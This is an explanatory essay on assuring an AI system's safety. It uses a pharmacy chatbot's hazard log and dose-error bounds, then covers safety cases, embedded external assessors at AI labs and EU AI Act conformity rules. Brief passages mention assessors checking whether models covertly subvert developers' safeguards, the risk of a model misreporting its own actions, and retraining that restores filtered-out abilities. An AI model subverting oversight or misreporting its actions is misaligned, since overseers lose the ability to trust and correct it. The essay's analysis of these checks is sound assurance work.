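The pharmacy chain needs a written record that links each hazard to the measures against it and the evidence that they work. Without one, a regulator or an engineer who joins next year would have to take the current engineers' word for why the assistant withholds some doses and sends some conversations to staff.

Safety engineers keep this trail in a hazard log, with one row per hazard. The row for wrong doses appears here on its side.

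| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A customer reads a dose that is wrong for their medicine and strength |
| Constraint | No dose reaches a customer unless it appears in the current leaflet for that medicine and strength |
| Measure | The app takes every dose from a database of leaflet doses. Ordinary software first compares the dose with a national medicines list and withholds it if the two differ |
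| Verification | An engineer reads the code that puts doses on the screen. Pharmacists check 3,000 database look-ups. Testers plant 300 errors in a copy of the database |
| Record | The signed review and test results, with the software version; a log of every dose shown, the version of its database entry and the result of the comparison |
| Owner | The chief pharmacist, who decides whether to accept the remaining risk |

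An assessor can read across the row to find any measure that nobody has verified, and read back to find any filter that isn't linked to a hazard. Such a filter is either unnecessary or guards against something nobody wrote down, and the team should find out which before anyone deletes it. The row also shows which checks to repeat after a change. If the chain buys its leaflet data from a new supplier, the pharmacists must repeat their 3,000 checks, but the engineer doesn't need to reread the screen code.

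In conventional engineering, engineers can trace every requirement to a particular piece of hardware or software. *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026) explains that this isn't possible with a trained model, because nobody can separate the behaviour that meets one requirement from the rest of the network. The pharmacy can trace "takes every dose from the database" to a short piece of code, but it can trace "works out which medicine the customer means" only to the whole model, so evidence for the second requirement has to come from trials.

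### How a design claim shortens a test

Suppose the chain wants to show that customers see a wrong dose in at most 1 in 100,000 conversations about doses. If it knows nothing about how the assistant works, it needs about 300,000 such conversations without a wrong dose, by the rule of three.

Knowledge of the design offers a shorter route. If doses come only from the database, a customer can read a wrong one only when the database entry is wrong and the comparison with the national list misses the error. The team can test these two steps separately:

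1. Pharmacists draw 3,000 look-ups at random from trial conversations and compare each entry with the manufacturer's current leaflet. If they find no errors, at most about 1 in 1,000 look-ups returns a wrong entry.
2. Testers plant 300 wrong entries in a copy of the database. If the comparison stops them all, it misses at most about 1 in 100.

The bound on wrong doses is then

1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000,

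the same as before, from 3,300 trials instead of 300,000. The trials are also cheaper, since a popular entry may come up fifty times in the sample but needs checking only once.

Each bound holds with 95% confidence, so the two hold together with at least 90% confidence. Confidence in their product is higher still, because one rate can exceed its bound while the product stays within the limit. Call the rate of wrong entries a and the miss rate b. The probability that both tests come out clean is about e^−(3,000a + 300b). A sum of two positive numbers is at least twice the square root of their product, so when ab equals 1/100,000, the sum in the exponent is at least

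2√(3,000 × 300 × 1/100,000) = 6.

An assistant that exceeds the limit would therefore pass both tests at most e⁻⁶ of the time, or about once in 400.

The multiplication is valid even if the two steps are not independent, because b is the miss rate among entries that are already wrong. However, the planted errors must resemble real ones. Testers might plant errors by moving a decimal point, which the comparison easily catches. Real errors may arise when a manufacturer changes a dose and both the database and the national list keep the old one, which comparing the two cannot catch. If a fifth of real errors are of this kind, the miss rate is at least 20% and the bound rises to about 1 in 5,000. With 200,000 conversations about doses a month, that allows 40 wrong doses instead of two.

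A third path to harm would weaken the argument more. The model might choose the entry for a medicine with a similar name. Both tests would pass, because that entry is correct and agrees with the national list, but the customer would read a dose meant for a different medicine. If this happens once in 2,000 conversations, it produces 100 wrong doses a month. The model might also write "just take two now" in its ordinary chat, and then doses would no longer come only from the database.

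The team has to close each such path or measure it. For example, it could remove the model's own text from the dose screen and have customers pick their medicine from photographs of the boxes. Each path left open needs its own bound, which may again require 300,000 conversations. The saving therefore depends on the word "only", which the 3,300 trials do not test. The team should still run about 3,000 whole conversations, which would probably reveal any forgotten path as common as 1 in 1,000.

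### The argument and the attempts to defeat it

A safety case sets out this reasoning so that others can challenge it. It consists of claims, arguments for them, and evidence. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) adds the scope within which the case holds. The writer starts with one broad claim and divides it until evidence can directly confirm each part. Reviewers then look for reasons each part might fail, which safety engineers call defeaters.

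The pharmacy's broad claim is that customers read a wrong dose in at most 1 in 100,000 conversations about doses. It covers only one version of the app and adults who ask about their own medicines.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Attempt to defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every dose on the screen comes from the database | One piece of code displays doses, and it accepts only an entry number | An engineer's review of the code | Can the model write a dose in ordinary chat? |
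| At most 1 in 1,000 look-ups returns a wrong entry | The sample follows what customers ask | 3,000 look-ups without an error | Has any leaflet changed since the check? |
| The comparison misses at most 1 in 100 wrong entries | The planted errors copy past mistakes in pharmacy databases | 300 planted errors, all stopped | Do the database and the national list share a source? |
| The entry is for the customer's own medicine | The customer picks the box from photographs | 300 customers, all correct | Do two strengths come in nearly identical boxes? |

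The evidence in the last row is too weak to support the broad claim, even if that row's defeater proves unfounded. Three hundred correct choices show only that customers pick the wrong box at most 1% of the time, and the claim needs a bound a thousand times lower. A team that had only multiplied the two bounds might have missed this. The chain could have customers scan the barcode on the box, or narrow the claim to errors in the database.

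The argument column is easy to skip because test results look convincing by themselves. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise a published template for an AI safety case because it goes straight from evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, with no argument connecting them. Skipping the argument in the pharmacy's third row would leave out the reason to think that planted errors resemble real ones, which is the weakest point in the calculation.

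### Safe because nobody found a fault

Safety cases have long been used outside AI. According to Feakins and colleagues, Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted them in 1965, and carmakers, hospitals and high-rise builders have since followed. Many engineers draw them in Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram in which a goal at the top branches down to the evidence.

AI developers took up the idea much later, for a narrower purpose. *Safety cases for frontier AI* suggested that a developer could use tests for dangerous capabilities to argue that a current system is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety assurance at the University of York, object that such a case presents a system as safe because its developer found no fault at release. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe because of engineering decisions throughout its development. Its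 makers test the effect of bird strikes, but those tests are only one part of the argument that the engine is safe. On this view, an AI safety case should begin before training, with questions such as which data to leave out, and continue until the developer retires the system.

Feakins and colleagues also find the hazards poorly defined. One influential framework covers only catastrophes that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. They ask whether a model with a wrongly specified goal becomes hazardous only above that threshold, and who decides. They add that developers justify safety cases by pointing to the success of such cases in older industries, and that this justification fails if developers use the term without adopting the methods.

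Their main criticism is right. As the pharmacy's calculation shows, a modest test supports a much stronger claim when combined with knowledge of the design. But the remedy is harder than the engine comparison suggests, because nobody can yet explain a large trained network the way an engine's designers can explain why a blade will hold. In the paper's example, on weapons of mass destruction, the developer trains the model on human feedback and then uses a further training method to reduce the remaining risk. The example gives no figures for how much risk either step removes, and the two methods may well fail on the same requests.

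Developers have since moved some way towards the critics' position. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Developers would then have to make the safety argument during training rather than waiting until release. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so it does not claim to have reached that standard.

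### An argument a certifier could use

Locherer and colleagues address the more practical problem of how an independent certifier with limited time could approve a machine whose safety depends on AI, such as a robot that must stop when a person comes near. They want the certifier to be able to examine each claim separately and find gaps without testing the whole system. The developer therefore has to make every safety requirement measurable and use models, methods and assumptions that an outsider can understand.

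Fixed tests alone are poor evidence that a product is safe. A certifier might check whether a sensor detects a black cylinder, but a trained detector could learn to recognise the cylinder without getting better at recognising people.

The paper also proposes safety performance indicators, which track whether a claim in the safety case still holds after release. While an ordinary performance figure might be the share of people that a detector finds, a safety performance indicator might count how often it misses the same person in successive camera frames. Five misses in a row would invalidate the claim and prompt an investigation. This requires something other than the detector to establish that a person was there, which is the difficult part for many products.

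The paper is a proposal and includes no trial in which a certifier used such an argument. Locherer and colleagues concede that smaller companies may struggle with the cost, and they encourage developers to start with simple models and compact neural networks. The pharmacy can follow this advice for its database and comparison software, but only partly for the assistant's conversation, because a language model is neither simple nor compact.

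### When the writers want to believe it

People whose job is to argue that a product is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. An engineer who built the comparison software will naturally test it by planting errors of the kind it was built to catch. Intel's designers made a similar mistake when they assumed certain cells in the Pentium were unreachable.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has criticised safety cases for their effects on how people reason, and thinks developers should focus on collecting evidence. Safety engineers have long used the term "paper safety" for the worst outcome, in which the case becomes a formality for approving a decision already made. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development. Their reply describes how people should write safety cases, but it doesn't address Greenblatt's worry about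 how writing them affects people's reasoning in practice.

The usual remedies help the team find and record evidence against its own claims. Before testing, the pharmacy can write down which results would refute each claim. It can hire pharmacists from outside to plant errors taken from real incidents, without telling the engineers what to expect. It can also keep failed tests and unanswered doubts in the document instead of deleting them once the team has an explanation.

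A more radical remedy is a "risk case", in which a second team argues that the product is dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report* repeated a suggestion that reviewers read one alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence examined risk cases and rejected them, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases, not accompany them. Neither point shows that an opposing argument would do harm. For the pharmacy, preparing a risk case would take two people perhaps a week, which seems worthwhile if it finds a weakness like the one in the fourth row.

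### What an outside assessor needs

An assessor who can only chat with the assistant has to run the 300,000 conversations. The shorter test requires access to the code, the database and the hazard log, as well as permission to plant errors.

The assessor also has to examine the whole product. An auditor who examined only the pharmacy's model would miss the second box that arrives after a lost connection. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had updated the control software without adequate review, and the pilots lacked the training to deal with its errors. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) uses the crashes to explain why aerospace auditors check how parts fit together. These auditors are independent and follow a traceable process. They test for a fault at the level where it occurs, so they test the whole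 system to find faults between components. Davis and colleagues screened 4,259 documents on AI audits and found 58 that dealt with integration. About two-thirds of those 58 proposed a method without applying an existing one.

Frontier developers need assessors to start earlier, because a model can do harm inside the company before its release. Apollo Research tests AI models for covert misbehaviour. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that this risk depends partly on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model.

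Access is of limited use if the company has made no definite claims. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains that AI companies do not make structured safety claims that outsiders could cleanly verify or refute, so talk of "auditing" them is premature. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) responds to this problem by basing the assessment on the developer's safety claims.

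### The terms of access in late 2026

Several companies now let outside assessors work inside their offices. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving six METR staff roughly the same access as its own employees, including company laptops and internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it wants outsiders to see the material and publish their conclusions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations.

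| Assessor and company | What it examines | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Models, safety practices and risk management | Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, but cannot veto a report |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information; what employees say needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |
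| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests of how models behave | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | As for METR at OpenAI; its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

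Apollo's assignment comes closest to checking a safety case. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' safeguards, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. An assessor could refute each claim, but none includes a number, so it is unclear how much evidence would be enough to confirm them.

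Under the rule about employees, if an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the pilot's limits. Transluce's staff get six weeks of access to a handful of models, the models' raw reasoning, and OpenAI's safety case documents, which Transluce says is not comparable to "employee-like" access. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings. The ban on Transluce publishing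 results about internal models is the most serious restriction, because it means the public learns nothing from the pilot about the models that could do harm inside the company.

Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Transluce's own description supports this argument. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, useful to OpenAI but not an independent check.

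METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows what deeper access can produce. METR used a private version of the report and other unpublished data. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. For this review, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories it announced in October. METR could disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material, so readers know how far they have to trust METR, though they cannot check the evidence themselves.

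Access alone does not guarantee a good assessment. Evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat, as Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, points out in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). All these access arrangements are voluntary, unlike the audits that some new laws require.

### Logs that answer later questions

An assessor who arrives a year after launch can use only what the product recorded. If the pharmacy's log contains the dose a customer saw but not the version of the database entry, nobody can tell whether the dose was correct that day. Engineers can start logging the version later, but only for future conversations.

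Records that a company keeps for regulators or repairs are often not enough to answer a question about safety. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) use driverless cars as their example in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*. Companies that tested these cars in California reported how often a car left automated mode (a "disengagement"). People compared companies by these figures, although one company might test on quiet roads and another in city traffic. Federal crash reports count crashes without the miles driven, and several reports may describe the same crash. Researchers could compare Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers because they knew how far the cars had driven, 7.14 million miles, as well as how often they had crashed. Even that comparison depends on choosing human drivers who face similar roads and conditions.

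Lin and colleagues therefore propose an "evaluation contract", which specifies what counts as an event, how many chances it had to occur, under what conditions, who records it and what the comparison will be. They mean it for comparisons between systems, but the pharmacy needs the same information to compare its assistant with last year's version or with its own pharmacists.

Suppose the chain receives 12 complaints about wrong doses in January and 18 in June, after updating the assistant in March. If conversations about doses rose from 200,000 to 400,000, the complaint rate fell from 6 to 4.5 per 100,000, so the rise in complaints doesn't show that the update made the assistant worse. The chain can calculate this rate only if the app counts all conversations about doses, including those that end without a complaint. Many customers who read a wrong dose will never complain, so pharmacists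 should also grade a random sample of conversations every month.

Ordinary software should write the log, because a model's account of its own actions may be wrong. Logs of medical conversations are a hazard, so the team has to decide before launch what it can leave out. For most questions about doses, it is enough to record the entry number, its version, the time and the result of the comparison, without the customer's words. If a dose later proves wrong, a separate, protected link to the account lets the chain telephone the people who read it.

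The chain should also log every dose that the comparison stops, because these are real errors and can show whether the planted ones were realistic. Suppose the comparison stops 95 wrong entries in its first year, and a review of the whole database finds five more that got through. The comparison has then missed 5% of real errors, five times the rate in the safety case, so the bound on wrong doses rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 20,000. At 200,000 conversations about doses a month, that allows ten wrong doses instead of two.

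## Passing legal assessment in the European Union

Much of the pharmacy's evidence, from the hazard log to the signed test results, could go straight into the file that the AI Act requires for a high-risk system. The Act regulates these systems much as older laws regulate lifts and toys. Before sale, the provider (the company that sells the system under its own name) must show that the system meets the legal requirements, which is called conformity assessment. The provider then applies the CE mark, which also appears on toys and kettles. None of this is required for products that are not high-risk, so the provider has to classify the product first.

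### Which systems are high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as marking exams, sorting job applications, scoring borrowers and identifying people from their faces. A system meant for one of these uses counts as high-risk unless it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does a narrow clerical task. A provider that relies on this exception must document its reasoning and register the system.

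A system is also high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product covered by one of the European safety laws listed in Annex I, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product. The listed laws cover products such as medical devices, lifts and toys.

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the definition of a safety component. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI used solely for aspects of convenience, efficiency, user assistance or quality control that are unrelated to safety does not qualify. AI also does not become high-risk just because the product containing it needs outside assessment for an unrelated reason, such as radio interference.

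The change is smaller than it appears, because the same article still covers any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety. The European Commission's guidance, written for the earlier wording, gives the example of AI that times the closing of lift doors. This AI is a safety component even if its maker only wants the lift to run efficiently, because a fault could injure someone. AI that picks music in a connected toy is not a safety component. Both examples would probably be classified the same way under the current wording.

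The definition can also influence design. A lift maker that uses AI to detect a hand between the doors takes on the high-risk duties, while one that uses a simple light sensor does not. This is mostly a good incentive, since engineers can check a light sensor by reading its design. But it could discourage a company from using an AI safeguard that would work better.

### One assistant under two purposes

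The software is identical under the pharmacy's original statement of purpose and its lawyers' narrower version, but the classification probably is not.

| Question | "Helps customers take their medicines correctly" | "Provides general information about medicines" |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a medical device? | Probably, because it informs decisions about a person's treatment | Probably not |
| Must an outside body assess it under device law? | Probably | No |
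| Is the use listed in Annex III? | No | No |
| Result under the AI Act | High-risk, with duties from 2 August 2028 | Not high-risk; the chain must still tell customers that they are talking to an AI |

According to the legal briefings website Mondaq, the Commission's draft guidelines treat a system's intended purpose as decisive, so a system whose purpose matches none of the uses in Annex III cannot be high-risk under that annex. The guidelines also assess several AI systems together if their joint output influences a decision about an individual, so a provider gains little by splitting a product into harmless-looking parts.

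The lawyers' wording may not be enough, because the intended purpose also depends on the technical documents, which describe an assistant that reads a customer's own prescriptions and shows the dose for them. A regulator could reasonably doubt that this is "general information". The crisis feature also needs a legal check, because Annex III includes systems for emergency patient triage. The pharmacy's classifier only passes conversations to staff, so it is probably outside that category, but a version that ranked customers by urgency would be closer to it.

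### The steps to the CE mark

The table follows a high-risk system through the Act and shows what each step examines.

| Step | What the provider does | Design, process or test results? |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Compares the intended purpose with the Act's lists | None of these; the stated purpose decides |
| Risk management | Finds hazards and reduces them, by design where technically feasible | Process and design |
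| Technical requirements | Builds in suitable data, logs, instructions, human oversight, accuracy and security | Design |
| Testing | Tests against metrics and thresholds fixed in advance | Test results |
| Quality management | Sets procedures for development, suppliers, changes and complaints | Process |
| Technical documentation | Compiles a file before sale and keeps it for ten years | All three, as the provider describes them |
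| Conformity assessment | Checks its own work, or submits it to a notified body | Mostly process and documents; a notified body can also run tests |
| Declaration and CE mark | Signs a declaration, applies the mark and, for most Annex III systems, registers them | Nothing new |
| Monitoring after sale | Collects experience from use and reports serious incidents | Results in use |

Article 9(8) requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. The pharmacy could use its limit of one wrong dose in 24,000 conversations about doses as its threshold. The Act gives no figures, so managers could still set a loose limit at the start.

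The Omnibus makes realistic testing easier for products like this. Providers of Annex III systems could already test with real users before sale, under an agreed plan with safeguards. The Omnibus extends this option to systems covered by any of the listed product laws, with a few exceptions, although those laws can add their own conditions. A supervised trial with the pharmacy's real customers would answer the objection that invented conversations differ from real ones.

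The technical file must contain the main design choices, the reasons for them, and dated, signed test reports. The pharmacy chain can easily explain why its app takes doses from a database, but it knows much less about how the model it bought was trained. Under the Omnibus, a provider and its suppliers must specify in writing what information and technical access the provider needs to comply, and either can be fined for failing to do so. But a company that has clearly ruled out turning its AI system into a high-risk one does not have to give its documentation to someone who does so anyway. The chain should therefore read the supplier's terms before choosing a model.

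After sale, providers must generally report a serious incident within 15 days, or ten if someone has died. Makers of medical devices report injuries under device law instead. A serious incident involves harm that has occurred, such as a death or a serious injury, so most failures never reach a regulator this way. On the pharmacy's assumptions, only about one wrong dose in 1,000 causes an injury it would have to report, so it would find a problem years earlier by sampling conversations than by waiting for a reportable injury. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027.

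### Who carries out the assessment

In a self-assessment, which the Act calls internal control, the provider checks that its quality management system complies, compares its technical file with the requirements, and confirms that it developed the product as the file describes. It then signs the declaration. No outsider has to read the file before the product goes on sale.

A notified body reviews the provider's quality management system and technical file, and can see the training and test data. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it can require more tests or run its own. As a last resort, it can examine the trained model, including its parameters. It returns for periodic audits.

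| System | Who assesses it | Duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III: biometric systems, such as face identification and emotion recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute for them; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex III: all other uses, such as hiring, exams and credit | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices, lifts, toys and other products under the laws in Section A of Annex I | Whoever the product law requires | 2 August 2028 |
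| Machinery | Whoever the Machinery Regulation requires | 2 August 2028 |

Software that rejects job applicants needs no assessment by an outside organisation, known as a notified body, although it can affect thousands of people. The Commission can extend notified-body assessment to such uses without a new law from Parliament.

Machinery has its own row because the Omnibus moved it out of the AI Act's main regime. The Commission must instead add equivalent AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. The Commission can also exempt other products from individual AI Act duties if the laws covering those products protect people at least as well.

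Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has followed harmonised standards. The Omnibus confirms that adding AI does not remove this option, but the manufacturer must also have applied standards, or the Commission's substitute for them, covering all of the Act's technical requirements, including risk management. Until those documents exist, manufacturers cannot use this option for products with AI.

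There must also be enough notified bodies with the right skills. Bodies already approved under a product law can assess high-risk AI for now if authorities have checked certain aspects of their competence, but they must apply for approval under the AI Act within 18 months. A new list of codes records what each body can assess, and systems built on generative AI have their own code. If the pharmacy's assistant is a medical device, the chain needs a body competent in both medical devices and generative AI.

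### What a harmonised standard gives a provider

The Act's requirements are broad. For example, it requires "appropriate" accuracy but does not specify how to measure it. The European Commission asks European standards bodies to write more detailed standards, then reviews each one against the law. If the Commission approves a standard, it publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.

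The standard produces a presumption of conformity only once it has been cited. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, the Commission explained that manufacturers who rely on a cited standard are automatically deemed to comply with the corresponding law. The presumption applies only to the requirements that the standard covers, and an authority can rebut it with evidence. Providers may also show compliance without using the standard, but then they have to persuade the assessor themselves.

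CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard written to support the AI Act, EN 18286, which covers quality management. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, the standards bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable on 14 October after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal. A provider that follows it can therefore claim the presumption of conformity for its quality management system.

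That presumption concerns how the company works rather than how safe its product is. The draft text in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) has clauses on management responsibility, development, suppliers, changes and incident reports. It explains that quality "can be understood as compliance" with the Act's requirements for providers. Two pharmacy chains could follow EN 18286 fully and still sell assistants with very different rates of wrong doses.

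Many companies already hold a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Smith reports in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the Commission's AI Office found the standard not fully aligned with the Act, so a company with the certificate is not presumed to comply with the Act. Medical device makers can, however, build the Act's requirements into the quality system they already run under device standards.

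The risk management standard, prEN 18228, matters more for design because it sets out the order in which providers should try measures. The Commission cannot cite it yet because it is still a draft. It went out for comment on 7 May 2026, and the catalogue entry for the CEN-CENELEC draft gives 30 March 2027 as its publication date. EN 18286 took about three months from adoption to citation. If the risk standard is published on schedule and cited as quickly, it will have legal force from about July 2027, five months before the first high-risk duties apply.

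Even then, the presumption could protect a weak product, because under the draft the provider decides how much risk is acceptable. The Commission's review is the last chance to ask for a firmer requirement.

Private bodies write these standards, but the standards have legal consequences, so how they are drafted is a matter of public concern. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) records a request to the Commission on 27 November to make the drafting process more open.

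### The case for and against the later dates

The European Union published the Omnibus on 24 July 2026, nine days before most high-risk duties would have begun. The Omnibus postponed the duties for Annex III systems by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It postponed the duties for systems that are high-risk because of product law by 12 months, to 2 August 2028.

The Omnibus justifies the delay mainly on the grounds that the standards were not ready and member states had been slow to set up the authorities and assessment arrangements. According to its recitals, applying the duties on time would have raised costs considerably, and countries might have interpreted the duties differently. A company could have spent heavily on its own reading of "appropriate" accuracy and then had to start again when the standard appeared.

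However, the Act's duties never depended on standards. A provider can analyse hazards, keep logs and set test thresholds without waiting for a standards committee, and companies that did so on time now compete with others that did not. Job applicants and borrowers also go without protections they were promised for 2026.

The transitional rule makes the delay longer for some products. If a provider lawfully sells one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling that type and model without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. A company could sell one copy of its hiring software in November 2027 and thousands more in 2029. If it then found a flaw that only a major redesign would fix, the redesign would make all the high-risk duties apply at once, which gives the company a reason to patch a bad design instead of replacing it. Systems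 intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

The delay is easiest to defend where a provider needs a notified body, since the provider cannot pass an assessment that nobody is ready to perform. But most of the Annex III systems that received the longer postponement are self-assessed and need no such body, so their delay is harder to defend.

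### When missing safeguards are the offence

The Omnibus also added a ban to Article 5 of the AI Act. Since 2 December 2026, the article has prohibited certain AI systems that generate or alter child sexual abuse material, or realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity, made without that person's explicit consent.

Apps built to "undress" people in photographs break the ban because producing such material is their intended purpose. The ban also reaches general image generators whose makers never wanted this use. Under paragraph 1a of the article, selling such a system is illegal if all of these conditions hold:

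- The system's design, training, capabilities or features make the material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome".
- A user can produce it without significant technical modification.
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards that reliably prevent the material, allowing for foreseeable misuse, and that correct misuse once someone observes or reports it.

Under Article 5, a regulator looks at the product itself, whereas for high-risk systems it looks for gaps in the procedure the provider has to follow. A missing safeguard can make the product illegal to sell, whatever the paperwork contains. The provider's intended purpose is no defence, because foreseeable misuse is enough for a breach. Breaches carry the Act's highest fines. For a large company, the maximum is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

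A recital gives an unranked list of measures that could count, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering outputs and detecting abusive users. Under the recital, measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. This wording is softer than "reliably prevent" in the article itself, which is the binding text.

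Neither gives a number. Suppose a service produces 10 million images a month, and one request in 1,000 is for a nude picture of a real person. A filter that stops 99% of these requests still lets through 100 pictures a month. The provider might call that state of the art, but a regulator could fairly say that a safeguard that leaves 100 victims a month is not reliable.

The ban is harder to apply to models with published weights, because anyone can retrain them. It covers only what users can do without "significant technical modification", a phrase the article does not define. In the protein experiments by Maiwald and colleagues, retraining that cost at most $80 in computing restored an ability that filtering had removed. A court might consider such retraining significant because it takes skill, or trivial because it costs so little. The recitals do take into account how a developer releases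 its model, including as open source, when describing the corrections it must make.

Compliance is also awkward to test, because the most direct test of a safeguard against child abuse material is to try to produce some, which is normally a crime. Under the Omnibus, the ban should not prevent such red teaming where national law provides a defence for it, so testers have to check the law of the country they work in. This adds to the value of measures that a developer can verify without producing the material, such as removing pictures of children or all nudity from the training data.

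The ban is narrower for companies that use AI systems. They break it only if they use a system intending to make the material, so an accidental output is not an offence. A private person acting at home is not a deployer under the Act, which leaves that case to criminal law.

If the pharmacy lets customers photograph a rash, it can avoid the problem by having the assistant reply in text and never return an altered picture. A feature that showed how the skin might look after treatment would need safeguards against people uploading photographs of someone else.

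### Whether self-assessment rewards paperwork

Critics of self-assessment object that a provider can pass by writing good documentation. The provider chooses the product's purpose, the acceptable risk, the tests and the thresholds, then judges its own documentation. A carefully designed product with thin documentation may therefore look worse than a carelessly designed one whose provider hired a good consultant.

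The incentives can also be weak. Suppose, as an invented example, that a company has a turnover of €2 billion and an authority has a 1 in 200 chance of finding a serious gap in any year. Fines for breaching the high-risk duties reach 3% of turnover, or €60 million, so the expected fine is at most €300,000 a year. The 13 pharmacists who check the doses that leaflets cannot settle cost €975,000 a year, at €75,000 each. A company that thought only about fines could save money by doing these checks badly, as long as it described them well.

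Supporters of self-assessment can reply that a signed file is a commitment that authorities can test later. Authorities can demand the documents, inspect the system and order it off the market. The Omnibus gives the AI Office similar powers over systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, with periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for companies that obstruct it. The file may also become evidence in a lawsuit under the Product Liability Directive. And a company that has to explain its design choices in writing may notice a bad one, as the pharmacy did when it filled in its hazard log.

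Notified bodies probably would not solve the problem either. They too spend much of their time on documents, the provider pays them, and there are still too few of them for AI. Sending every hiring tool to a notified body could lead to long waits and quick reviews.

The critics are right that the Act checks more firmly that a process exists than that the result is safe. But changing what the file has to contain would help more than changing who reviews it. A page stating that "risks were assessed and mitigated" gives an inspector no result to check. The pharmacy's file records how many of 300 planted errors its software missed, so it can show that the software falls short, and an inspector could repeat the test in an afternoon. Article 9(8) already requires thresholds. Authorities could make this requirement much more useful by asking each provider why it chose its threshold and by rerunning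 a sample of the tests themselves.

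## Certification of medical devices, vehicles and aircraft, and changes after approval

A company can put a hiring tool on the European market by signing its own declaration. But for aircraft, and to varying degrees for cars and medical devices, an authority examines the design before anyone may sell the product. These older certification systems have a long record, including two famous failures. They now have to cover AI components that nobody can fully understand and that their makers want to keep changing after approval.

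### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) studied device recalls from 1983 to 1989 and traced about 44% of the quality problems behind them to faults in the design. Those faults would have been in every device even if manufacturing had been perfect. In 1996, the agency added design controls to its quality rules.

Under design controls, the maker writes down what the device must do, then verifies and validates the design. The maker also reviews the design at planned stages and records every change. According to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, the American rules have incorporated ISO 13485, the international quality standard for devices, since 2 February 2026.

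The FDA examines riskier devices more thoroughly before they go on sale. For the riskiest, such as heart valves, it reviews clinical evidence and normally inspects the maker's quality system. Most other devices that need its permission go through the 510(k) process, in which the maker submits documents and test results to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, called the predicate. The FDA usually clears these devices without first inspecting how the maker designed them.

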